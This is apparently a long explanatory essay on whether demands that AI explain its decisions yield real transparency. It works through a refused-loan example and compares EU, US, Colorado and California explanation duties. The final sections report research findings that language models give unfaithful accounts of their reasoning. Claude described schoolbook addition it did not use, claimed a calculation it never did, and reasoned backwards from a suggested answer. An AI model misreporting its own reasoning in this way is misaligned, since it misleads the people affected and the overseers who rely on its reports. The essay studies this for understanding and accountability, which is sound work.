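# Do demands that AI explain its decisions produce transparency or reassuring theatre?

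## What is being asked for when an AI decision must be explained?

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes or materially shapes. Banks use such systems to grant or refuse credit, employers to screen job applicants, and schools to choose whom to admit. Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that tries to make the systems' outputs understandable to people. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, trace the field back to MYCIN, a medical AI system of the 1970s with a significant explanation component. The label XAI came decades later, from a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency.

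Engineers were an early audience for explanations, because they needed to see how a system worked in order to repair it. Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, describe how regulators then adopted explanations to protect the people these systems judge. This led to the idea of a "right to explanation", which commentators often trace to the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR. When a model refuses someone, an engineer asks why in order to find a fault, while the person refused wants to know whether the refusal was right and what she can do about it. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system and answers for the result, could give her several quite different things.

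### One refused loan, five explanations

Suppose a bank turns down a woman's loan application. The bank uses a scorecard (the figures are invented). An applicant gets two points for every $100 of monthly income, loses three for every $100 of monthly debt repayments, and loses four for every payment missed in the past two years. The bank lends to applicants who score 38 or more. She earns $2,800 a month, repays $600 and has missed one payment, so her score is 56 − 18 − 4 = 34.

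The bank could give her the decision rule. It consists of weights, which a learning algorithm fitted to the records of past borrowers, and a cut-off, which managers chose. With both, she could work out her own result and anyone else's. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) uses this kind of model, linear and built on a few well-understood features, as its example of a system that people can read directly. But Martens and colleagues point out that deployers usually combine a model with business rules, blacklists and whitelists, so even a readable model may be only part of the decision rule.

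Or the bank could send a feature attribution, a set of numbers that divides responsibility for an output among the inputs. The bank could get these numbers by comparing her with a typical applicant, here someone who earns $3,500, repays $300 a month and has missed no payments.

| | Her points | Typical applicant's points | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 56 | 70 | −14 |
| Debt repayments | −18 | −9 | −9 |
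| Missed payments | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| Total | 34 | 61 | −27 |

Income accounts for about half of the gap. Calculating the shares takes only subtraction with a scorecard, but with a complicated model, a second algorithm has to estimate them from how the model's output changes with its inputs. The shares also depend on which "typical applicant" someone chooses for the comparison.

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. For example, the bank would have approved her if her income had been $3,000. Software finds such statements by running altered applications through the model until the decision changes, which doesn't require access to the model's internals. It usually finds more than one. She would also have reached 38 with no missed payment, and 40 with repayments of $400. She cannot undo a missed payment, but she might pay down a debt.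 A change that the person can make and that would turn the refusal into an approval is called recourse. The bank decides which counterfactual to send. Martens and colleagues imagine a lender that tells a woman to raise her income, stay longer in her job and borrow less, but doesn't tell her that the model would have approved her if she had been a man.

Feature attributions and counterfactuals are both post-hoc explanations, meaning that a separate method produces them after the system has made its decision. The other two candidates are written in prose.

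A loan officer might write that the bank refused the applicant for "insufficient employment stability". The officer draws on the applicant's file, the bank's lending policy, experience with other borrowers and perhaps the score. Martens and colleagues use this phrase as an example of an explanation that conflicts with the model, because their model does not use employment stability. The scorecard here does not use it either. But the sentence could be true if the officer made the decision and took the score only as advice.

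The last candidate is the self-explanation, which requires the bank to replace the scorecard with a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text. The model reads her application and returns a refusal, and the bank then asks it why. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, stress that the model generates its answer by the same process that generated the refusal, without access to any record of how the refusal came about. It has the application, the refusal and what it learned in training about how people explain refusals. A bank can also have a language model write up the scorecard's result in friendly sentences. That text is not a self-explanation, because another system made the decision, and its accuracy depends on what the bank feeds in and on what the language model adds or drops. An applicant who receives a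 well-written letter may be unable to tell which kind of explanation it contains.

### Why a neural network's internals do not read as reasons

A bank that uses a scorecard can always explain its decisions by publishing the rule, but this doesn't work for a bank that uses a large neural network. The network takes the application as a list of numbers, multiplies them by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, passes the sums through a simple function, and repeats the procedure through many layers. Some networks have billions of weights, and training adjusts them until the outputs fit the examples. Nothing in this procedure requires any one weight to stand for an idea such as "too much debt", and the same weights contribute to the decisions about everybody else. If the bank printed all the weights, it would have stated its rule completely and accurately, but nobody could find the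 reason for a decision by reading them.

In *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Sokol and Flach (2021) adopt a distinction between systems that are opaque because their owners keep them private and systems that are too complex for any human to comprehend. They add that comprehension comes in degrees and varies with the audience. A law can address secrecy by forcing a bank to disclose a secret scorecard, but ordering disclosure cannot make a complex network simple.

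A model's complexity makes more than one question hard to answer. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* cites Anders Søgaard's distinction between inference opacity, where experts cannot say why a given input leads to a given output, and training opacity, where they cannot say how the training data produced the weights. Inference opacity keeps the applicant from learning why she was refused, and training opacity keeps her from learning whether the model picked up a prejudice from the bank's past lending.

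People also want a story, and *Non-Asimov Explanations Regulating AI through Transparency* (2021) raises the possibility that no one can give them one. An AI system can reach its outputs by a huge number of paths. A list of them would satisfy no one, and a coherent narrative that covers them all may not exist, or people may be unable to construct it. If regulators require such a narrative before permitting a system, they will in many cases effectively ban it.

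*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) gives this worry a mathematical form. It treats the model as a function and measures complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that can compute it, known as Kolmogorov complexity. An explanation with no errors must then be as complex as the model itself. This is no problem for the scorecard, which three weights and a cut-off describe completely, but an error-free explanation of a network with intricate behaviour would be as unreadable as the network. Any simpler explanation will be wrong about some cases, so a regulator who limits both the complexity of an explanation and its error may be asking for something that cannot exist. On this analysis, a law that demands "full explainability" without naming a tolerable error is asking for the impossible.

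However, the theorem is about explanations of a whole model, and one applicant needs far less. "At $3,000 we would have approved you" can be exactly true of her case without describing the rest of the function. So the theorem rules out a complete and readable account of a complex network, but it does not rule out a short, accurate explanation of a single decision.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

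An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes what actually produced the decision, and plausible to the degree that it convinces its reader, whether or not it is faithful. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) defines the terms similarly for language models, calling an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the model's reasoning and plausible if it is coherent with human reasoning.

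If the scorecard alone made the decision, the letter about employment stability is plausible but not faithful. Agarwal and colleagues reproduce a similar case involving a language model. The question was whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" is plausible, with "implausible" as option A and "plausible" as option B. The model chose B, with the explanation that throw-ins are common in football and a player like Silva could certainly take one. When the two options were swapped, the model chose B again, which now meant "implausible", with the explanation that midfielders like Silva do not typically take throws. Both explanations sound plausible, but neither mentions the order of the options, which was the only thing that had changed.

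An explanation can be faithful without being plausible. Suppose the bank's language model refuses an application that it would have approved with one comma removed. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a change this small can alter a model's output. A letter that gave the comma as the reason would be faithful, but the applicant would take it for a clerical error or a joke.

Plausibility is easier to check than faithfulness. Researchers can measure plausibility by asking readers whether they find an explanation convincing, though a doctor and a patient may well disagree about the same text. Nobody can directly observe what produced a large model's output, so researchers estimate faithfulness through proxies. These proxies rest on different assumptions, and the results can vary by task and model. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes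 faithfulness as an open validation problem. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that commercial demand for user-friendly products makes the problem worse by rewarding explanations that sound right.

### The case against demanding explanations, and the reply

The applicant is the person least able to tell a faithful letter from a merely plausible one. Peter Norvig, then Google's research director, used this difficulty to make an early case against relying on explanations. He was speaking in Sydney on June 22, 2017, according to Axios' *The battle behind making machines more human-like* (2017). Computerworld's *Google's research chief questions value of 'Explainable AI'* reports that he began with people, who tend to decide first and produce an explanation when someone asks. He suggested that machine learning might end up in the same place, with one system trained to give the answer and another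 trained to explain it. His example was an applicant who is refused a loan and told he had too little collateral. That may be the real reason, or the lender may have disliked the colour of his skin, and he "can't tell from that explanation". Someone who examines the lender's decisions across many cases can detect a bias that no single decision reveals.

Norvig still thought explanations were good to have, as long as there were other checks too. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, dismissed the need for explainable AI. *Why I agree with Geoff Hinton*, a Data Science Central blog post, acknowledges that a range of experts thought he was wrong. Taken to its conclusion, this scepticism about explanations makes a legal duty to explain worse than useless, because the duty forces the system to produce a story when regulators could be checking how well it performs.

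But checks on the bank's performance don't explain why a particular applicant was refused. Suppose the missed payment on her file belongs to a stranger with a similar name. The bank's overall figures may show no bias, but she is still four points short because of someone else's debt. She will discover the mistake only if the bank tells her that a missed payment counted against her. An explanation that mentioned only the missed payment would be badly incomplete, but it would be enough to get her the loan.

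Other defenders say that the bank owes her reasons regardless of what she does with them. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues find that giving reasons serves four purposes in law: making decisions better and more just, supporting due process, respecting the people on both sides as agents, and strengthening the decision-maker's authority. Giving reasons shows respect even when no appeal is possible. Supreme courts publish their reasons although the losing party cannot appeal further, and that party can then criticise the reasons in public.

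On some accounts, a reason can justify a decision without describing the machinery that produced it. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli observes that even high-stakes official decisions usually come with reasons in everyday psychological terms, and argues that such reasons will often be enough to judge whether an automated decision is justified. *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* goes further, arguing that only the quality of the justifying reasons matters, whatever lay behind the decision. Norvig's loan is the hard case for both views, because too little collateral is a good reason to refuse a loan and a lender who discriminates can always cite it.

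Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that giving reasons improves human decisions because people who must write their reasons down think more slowly and worry about reviewers and reputation. A prediction-making machine is under no such pressure. They find that explaining AI decisions to end users serves only the last of their four purposes for giving reasons, the authority of the decision maker, and conclude that in some cases a right to explanation could do more harm than good to the people it is meant to help. The argument is strong when applied to the machine but weaker when applied to the deployer, whose staff chose the model, set the cut-off and signed the letter, and can feel that pressure.

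### Inform, enable, bind

The disagreement is easier to handle once it is clear what an explanation is supposed to do for the person who gets it. Three tests separate the possibilities.

An explanation is informative if it is faithful to how the decision was made and uses terms its reader can follow. A printout of a neural network's weights is faithful but doesn't inform an applicant, who can't follow it.

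An explanation enables the applicant if she can act on it or contest the decision. Contestability is the practical ability to challenge a decision and have it corrected, which requires a reason to argue with, a procedure, and someone with the power to make the correction. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. If the applicant believes the letter about employment stability, she might turn down a new job at $3,000 a month, although that income would have raised her score to 38 and got her the loan. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that a faithful explanation can also fail to enable someone if it is too technical for them to use.

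An explanation binds the deployer if someone can hold the deployer to it. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* defines accountability as an obligation to justify one's conduct to another party, with the prospect of a sanction if that party finds the justification inadequate. If the loan applicant comes back earning $3,000 with everything else unchanged, and the bank may refuse her again under a new model, then its counterfactual accurately described the past decision but did not commit the bank to anything. According to *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, people who give reasons tend to adjust their later conduct to match, but AI explanation systems do not. Any commitment therefore has to come from the deployer or from those with power over it.

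Theatre is an explanation that fails all three tests but still raises confidence. Martens and colleagues describe something close to this when they warn that explanations may create an "illusion of accountability". An explanation can be unfaithful without being theatre. Suppose the bank's appeals officer must reverse the refusal if the applicant proves ten years with one employer. The letter about employment stability was false about the scorecard, but it gave her a ground to contest the refusal and committed the bank to the reason it stated. The same letter would be theatre if it came with no appeal and no commitment, and the applicant went home believing that the bank had weighed her case with care. If she remained as suspicious as before, the letter would have failed her just as badly, but it would not be theatre because it had not reassured her.

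## What does the law require an explanation to contain?

None of the main laws on automated decisions requires a narrative explanation, meaning connected prose explaining why the deployer decided as it did. A narrative is one way to comply, but a counterfactual or a short list of factors is often enough. The laws differ much more in the content they require: some make the deployer report what actually drove the decision, while others require little more than a statement that an automated system took part.

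### The GDPR and "the logic involved"

Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits some automated decisions by giving people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a statute authorises it, or the person has consented. A bank that relies on contract or consent must still let the applicant have a human intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision.

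Article 22 does not mention an explanation. The word appears only in recital 71, part of the preamble, and recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties. For years, lawyers disagreed about whether the "right to explanation" existed. Article 15(1)(h) provided a stronger basis for such a right. It lets people ask an organisation whether it makes automated decisions about them and, if it does, entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. A bank could read those words as requiring only a leaflet on how credit scoring works, while a rejected applicant could read them as requiring the bank to tell her why it refused her.

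### A phone contract for ten euros a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU adopted a reading much closer to the applicant's. The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her insufficiently creditworthy. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to tell her about the logic involved. The agency went to court, claiming that a trade secret excused it from telling her more than it already had.

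The agency had told CK only her score and that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian federal court found that this did not let her understand how the agency had arrived at the score. But the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough, although the agency had told her nothing more. The score it sent her also showed very good credit standing, so the explanation, though short and readable, seemed to describe a different calculation from the one that had lost her the contract.

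CK sued to have the ruling enforced, and a Vienna court appointed an expert to determine what the agency had to tell her. The expert said it should disclose the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. It should also list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer. With all this she could have worked out her own score, as the loan applicant could with the bank's scorecard. The Vienna court feared that without a check of this kind any company could send people false information, and it asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

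In February 2025 the Court held that people have a genuine right to an explanation of how the system works and of the result it produced in their case. The organisation must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, concisely and in plain language, so that people can understand which of their data it used. It must do this even if the system is complex. The Court derived this right from the right to contest a decision, because people cannot argue effectively against a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it.

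However, the Court did not adopt the expert's list. It held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy the duty, since neither is concise and intelligible. A printout of a neural network's weights would therefore fail too. The Court suggested that the Vienna judges could instead accept a statement of how far a change in CK's data would have changed the result, which is effectively a counterfactual explanation. On this view, a bank could comply by writing that it would have approved the loan at an income of $3,000. The same method might help CK less, because the expert's examples of the data in question were date of birth, address and sex, and she could not change her date of birth to get a phone contract. But if the score did depend on such data, an accurate counterfactual would give her grounds for complaint, even if it did not show her how to get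 a different result.

The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. A bank in Vienna that based its decision on the scorecard and then sent the letter about employment stability would be breaking the law, however sensible the letter sounded. The Court applied the same standard in CK's case, so if the agency's real assessment differed from the favourable one it had sent her, the agency had to explain how it reached the real one.

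The judgment did not give CK a way to tell whether an explanation is true. The Court pointed out that people can use their general right of access to check the data about them, which would expose a stranger's missed payment on the loan applicant's file. But it gave them no similar right to check the explanation itself, so in practice someone else has to do that, possibly a data protection authority or a court. If an organisation thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to one of these bodies, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court held that the GDPR does not permit Austria's rule, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. A judge can therefore inspect a calculation that the applicant never sees, but only if she persists in taking the case to court. CK obtained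 this judgment more than five years after she had first won.

### Models that nobody can explain

The Court ruled out complexity as an excuse, but it did not say how an organisation should explain a system that its own engineers cannot follow. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, addressed this problem in draft guidance published on April 21, 2026. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), the draft covers the content, timing and presentation of explanations. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) reports that the authority sees automated decisions becoming more common in fields from online car hire to lending.

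The draft places models on a scale from insightful to opaque. No current technique explains the opaque ones sufficiently, according to the draft, and asking a language model to explain itself does not produce a valid explanation.

Under the Court's judgment, a bank that lets an opaque model decide alone owes each refused applicant an explanation that, in the authority's view, nobody can yet give. The bank would have to switch to a model it can explain or stop letting the model decide alone. The draft may be stricter here than the judgment requires, because the Court was willing to accept a counterfactual, and software can find true ones even for an opaque model. The authority's best answer is probably that one true counterfactual, which the bank picks from many, reveals very little about the principles the model applied.

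A bank could also try to avoid having to explain a decision by putting a loan officer between the model and the applicant, because Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. The Court had already limited this option in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, when it held that producing a score can itself be the automated decision if the company that receives the score draws strongly on it. A credit agency can therefore owe the explanation, not only the business that turns the customer away. But if an officer really does weigh the file, the decision falls outside Article 22, and the applicant's claim to know the logic becomes much weaker. A strict rule for opaque models thus gives banks a reason to add a human, who might improve the decisions or merely approve them.

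Nobody has to follow the draft yet. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority's inquiry into right to explanation in automated decision-making* (2026) lists the close of the consultation on May 26, 2026 as the last step, after which the authority began to process the responses. The finished guidance was due later that year, according to the programme for the authority's May workshop, CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*. Even the finished guidance will be one regulator's reading of the GDPR, and a court may read the law differently.

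### The AI Act and the role of the system

The EU's AI Act fills part of the gap left when a human is involved in a decision. Its Article 86, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, applies when a deployer decides "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except those used in critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes that systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. Article 86 could therefore help a loan applicant even if the loan officer treated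 the score only as advice.

Article 86 of the AI Act requires less than the GDPR does as interpreted by the Court of Justice. A bank could describe the system's role by writing that the officer considered a credit score along with the file. The "main elements of the decision" might be the applicant's income, debts and missed payment, or whatever grounds the officer wrote down. The article has no equivalent of the Court's phrase "actually applied". A court could still interpret it to require a faithful explanation, since a false account of the system's role is hardly meaningful. Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so applicants refused by a machine alone will mostly rely on the GDPR.

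On the text of the amended AI Act, the right to an explanation in Article 86 already applies. In July 2026 the EU postponed large parts of the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for the requirements on Annex III systems. But the amended Article 113, *Entry into Force and Application*, postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. It sets no separate date for Article 86, which therefore keeps the general date of August 2, 2026.

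Whether anyone can use it is less certain. Article 86 depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections. An applicant could argue that the article refers to the list in Annex III, which exists regardless of the postponement. But the amended Article 111(2) might still block the claim, because it exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the Chapter III date, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that bought its scoring software in 2025 and leaves its design unchanged might owe no explanation under the AI Act for years. Public authorities have until August 2, 2030 to comply. The postponed sections also contain suppliers' duty to make high-risk systems understandable to the organisations that use them. If Article 86 does bind a bank today, the bank has to explain the role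 of a system that its supplier does not yet have to make understandable.

Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) reports that the Act's "transparency obligations" apply from August 2, 2026. These cover matters such as marking AI-generated images and text, and do not entitle anyone to a reason for a refusal. The AI Omnibus amends the AI Act and two product-safety laws, but leaves Article 22 of the GDPR and the judgment in CK's case unchanged. The European Commission has proposed rewording Article 22 in a separate bill.

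### Principal reasons in American lending

American lenders had to give reasons long before there were any AI laws. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the federal rule that implements it, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must send an adverse action notice, which either states the reasons or tells the applicant that she can ask for them. The lender must give specific, principal reasons that accurately describe the factors it considered or scored. It can't just say that she fell short of the qualifying score. Since the bank's scorecard ignores employment, the bank may not cite her length of employment, even though the rule's sample form lists that as a reason.

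This requires an explanation to be faithful, whether the decision was made by a loan officer, a scorecard or a neural network. It does little to ensure that the explanation is useful, because the official commentary on Regulation B lets a lender name a factor without saying how or why it counted against the applicant. The bank could write only "income", and she would not learn that another $200 a month would have been enough.

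The lender also has some choice about which reasons count as principal. For scoring systems, the commentary accepts several methods, including finding the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or comparing her with applicants who only just passed. Suppose the typical applicant from the earlier example is the average of all applicants, and those who only just pass earn $2,700, repay $400 a month and have missed one payment.

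| | Her points | All applicants | Narrowly approved applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 56 | 70 | 54 |
| Debt repayments | −18 | −9 | −12 |
| Missed payments | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| Total | 34 | 61 | 38 |

Her biggest shortfall against all applicants is income, at 14 points. Compared with those who narrowly passed, her income is slightly better and her only shortfall is debt repayments, at 6 points. The bank could truthfully give either as the main reason. She might respond to the first notice by looking for a better-paid job and to the second by paying down a loan, though both would accurately describe the same scorecard.

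The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that writes Regulation B, has issued two circulars on AI. The first, in 2022, stated that lenders must give specific reasons even when their algorithms are too complex for them to explain. The second, in 2023, added that a lender may not pick the nearest reason on the sample form if it is not the real one. The circulars are policy statements about how the bureau reads Regulation B, not rules. The duty to give accurate reasons comes from the regulation itself, so it holds even if an administration abandons the circulars. A change of policy can, however, affect how actively the bureau looks for lenders who give the wrong reasons.

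### Colorado gives up assessments for notices

Regulation B covers credit. In 2024 Colorado passed a law that also covered decisions about jobs, housing, education and other matters. It focused on the systems themselves and would have required deployers to manage their risks and assess their impact. Businesses criticized these duties, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado enacts new law regulating automated decision-making technology* (2026). The National Law Review (2026) describes two years of delays, failed amendments and a federal lawsuit. In May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which drops the general duty to assess impact and relies on notices to the people affected.

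The new law applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027 in which the system's output was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome, even if the system did not decide alone. The deployer must announce beforehand that it uses such a system, and a prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has thirty days to send her a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it. It must also explain how she can correct her data, ask for a human to review the decision, and find out the system's name, version and developer and the kinds and sources of personal data it used.

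The list does not include the reason for the decision. An employer could write: "We did not select you for interview. A screening system ranked the applications, and our recruiter took the ranking into account." This describes the system's role accurately but doesn't tell the candidate why she ranked low. The 2024 law would have required a statement of the principal reasons, so Colorado reduced what the notices must contain at the same time as it dropped the assessments. The attorney general must adopt rules by January 1, 2027 that clarify the required contents of the notices. These rules may set standards for describing a system's role and could require more than the employer's two sentences, but the statute doesn't oblige them to.

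The law does address reasons in its rules on human review. If the candidate asks for a review, the reviewer must have enough information to understand "the principal factors used to generate the output" and the power to override the decision. The reviewer must also look at the underlying evidence and not simply default to what the system produced. These requirements are demanding, but the deployer has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Oddly, the candidate has to decide whether to seek a review, and what to argue in it, without the factors that the reviewer is supposed to know. The right to correct data is more concrete. It would let the loan applicant remove the stranger's missed payment from her file, but it does not extend to opinions, predictions or scores.

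The loan applicant would get a fuller explanation than the job candidate. Colorado accepts a lender's Regulation B notice if it also meets the state's requirements, so a bank can add a few lines about its scoring system to the reasons that federal law already requires. The job candidate may get only a few lines about the employer's system. Neither would necessarily be told that a language model wrote the letter, because Colorado's law does not cover the mere communication of a decision.

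Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. People cannot sue over a missing or useless notice. Unless the violation was knowing or repeated, the attorney general must first give the company sixty days to fix it, if it can be fixed. The legislature assumed the work would need 0.4 of a full-time post and set aside $46,190 for the financial year 2026–27, half of which falls before the duties begin.

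Peter Norvig's point about biases that no single decision reveals applies here. An assessment of the whole system could reveal that it ranks older candidates lower, but thousands of separate letters will reveal this only if somebody collects and compares them. New York City chose to assess whole systems and requires bias audits of hiring tools. Colorado's discrimination law still applies, and the 2026 act states that using an automated system is no defence, but a candidate has to suspect discrimination before suing. However, the loan applicant could not have found the error in her file from an assessment kept at the company, and the 2026 act at least guarantees her a letter.

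### California's rules on request

California's privacy regulator has adopted similarly worded rules, and businesses that already use automated systems for significant decisions must comply by the same date, January 1, 2027. When a person asks, the business has to explain in plain language why it used the system, how the system processed her information to produce its output about her, and how the business used that output to decide. The explanation must include information about her own case, and it goes beyond Colorado's notice by covering the system's logic as well as its role.

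The rules apply only if the system replaces human decision-making or comes close to it. They don't cover a business if someone who can interpret the output considers it along with other information and has the authority to change the decision. Businesses may also withhold trade secrets. The woman with the loan would probably get little from the rules, because California's privacy law exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law already governs. A rejected job applicant is more likely to use them if she knows to ask.

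### The duties compared

In the table, an account counts as usable if it must give the person something to act on or contest.

| Duty | Faithful account | Usable account | Description of the system's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h), after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | Required: the procedure and principles "actually applied" | Required: concise, intelligible and sufficient to contest the decision | Included in the account of the procedure |
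| Regulation B | Required: the principal reasons, accurately described | Limited: specific factors, but not how or why they counted | Not required |
| California's rules | Largely required: how the system processed the person's data, minus trade secrets | Limited: plain language, but only on request | Required |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Uncertain: depends on how courts read "main elements of the decision" | Limited: "clear and meaningful", with no stated link to a challenge | Required |
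| Colorado, Senate Bill 26-189 | Not required | Limited: no reasons, but routes to data correction and human review | Required, and the core of the notice |

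## Does a language model's account of its decision match what produced it?

In its draft guidance, the Dutch authority does not accept a language model's own explanation as valid. Some researchers agree, arguing that such a model cannot explain itself. Others have found that its explanations carry information about how it behaves. To see why they disagree, suppose that the bank replaces its scorecard with a language model and sends applicants whatever the model writes when asked to explain its decision.

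### One word at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It processes all the text so far and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The bank supplies its lending instructions and the woman's application, and the model produces "Refuse". When the bank then asks "Why?", the model produces its explanation by the same procedure. It might produce "The", then "applicant's", then "repayments", each time working from the application, the refusal and the explanation so far.

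The software has no separate mode for looking up what caused the refusal. The network can retrieve numbers it calculated while processing earlier parts of the text, and these may contain information about why "Refuse" ranked highest. But ordinary training does not require the model to turn those numbers into an accurate account. It mostly teaches the model to produce text that resembles what people write or that people approve of.

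Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a model can give different outputs and different explanations when run twice on the same input. If the bank asked twice, it might get one letter about debt and another about income. They also note that asking for an explanation can change the decision itself, so a bank that tested its model without asking for reasons would have to test it again if it later started asking for them.

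The bank could also tell the model to reason in writing before it decides, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. A sentence such as "repayments take about a fifth of her income, which is high" then becomes part of the text from which the model produces its decision, and may make a refusal more likely. An account written after the decision cannot have contributed to it.

Even when a model writes its reasoning before its answer, that reasoning can contribute little or nothing to the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes to see whether the answer changed. The answer depended on the written reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

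### The argument that models cannot explain themselves

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a model's account of its own output is not a real explanation because of how the model generates it. An explanation should draw on what was involved in producing the output, such as the training data, the weights or the numbers the network calculated along the way. The model instead writes its account by predicting more tokens, and if it has no access to information about how it produced the output, the account cannot reflect that information. Asking for the answer and the explanation together may improve the answer, but it doesn't give the explanation a better source. Sarkar calls these texts "exoplanations" because they look like explanations but are outside the process they seem to describe.

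Sarkar illustrates the harm with the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had tried to check a case by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and ChatGPT answered that it was and that it could be found in legal databases. The story shows how readily people trust a confident answer. It is weaker evidence about models' explanations of their own decisions. The lawyer asked about a court case and could have checked the answer by searching those databases, but an applicant who wants to know why a model refused her has nothing similar to search.

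The argument depends on the information being out of reach, which may not be entirely true because a network can fetch some of its earlier results. An explanation can also be accurate without that access. Suppose the model learned from its training text that heavy debt leads to refusals. That same association could make it refuse the applicant because of her debt and then write that debt was the reason. Sarkar judges an explanation by where it comes from, but faithfulness depends on whether it matches the cause of the decision.

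Still, the argument shows that nothing in the procedure guarantees a match. A bank cannot call its letters accurate just because the model that made the decisions also wrote them. To show that they are accurate, it needs some independent knowledge of what produced the decisions.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's researchers obtained such knowledge by looking inside its language model, Claude. They find patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts and trace how these patterns affect one another. To test whether a pattern affects the answer, they alter it. While Claude was working out the capital of the state containing Dallas, they replaced the pattern for Texas with the one for California, and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

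The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small version of the model, to give the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, and it answered 95. They found two processes running side by side. One estimated the size of the answer, with patterns for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a pattern for a sum near 92. The other handled only the last digits and worked like an entry in a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gave 95, the number close to 92 that ends in 5. At school, people learn instead to add 6 and 9, write down the 5, carry the 1, and then add it to the 3 and the 5.

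When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school, including carrying the 1. This is a correct way to add the two numbers, but it does not match the processes the researchers had found. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide. Similarly, training text contains many explanations of why banks refuse loans, and a model that refused one could repeat such an explanation regardless of what had led to its decision.

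A single arithmetic example is weak evidence about loan decisions, and the method takes too much work to use on every loan application. According to Anthropic, it captures only a fraction of the model's computation and takes a few hours of human work even for a prompt of a few dozen words.

The researchers also found a faithful explanation. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, Claude's written reasoning matched its internal steps. Another problem required the cosine of a large number, which Claude could not easily calculate. Claude wrote that it had done the calculation, but the researchers found no evidence of one. When the prompt added that someone had worked out the whole problem by hand and got 4, Claude worked backwards from that answer. Its next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so it gave the cosine as 0.8. All three pieces of reasoning could pass for ordinary working,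 and a reader could tell them apart only by knowing the right answer or seeing inside the model.

### Planting a cue

Most tests of faithfulness need no access to the model's internals. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added cue, such as a sentence claiming that a professor believes the answer is D. If the model switches from B to D, the cue very probably caused the change, and an explanation that discusses only the subject of the question omits that cause. The disclosure rate is the share of these switched answers in which the model acknowledges the cue.

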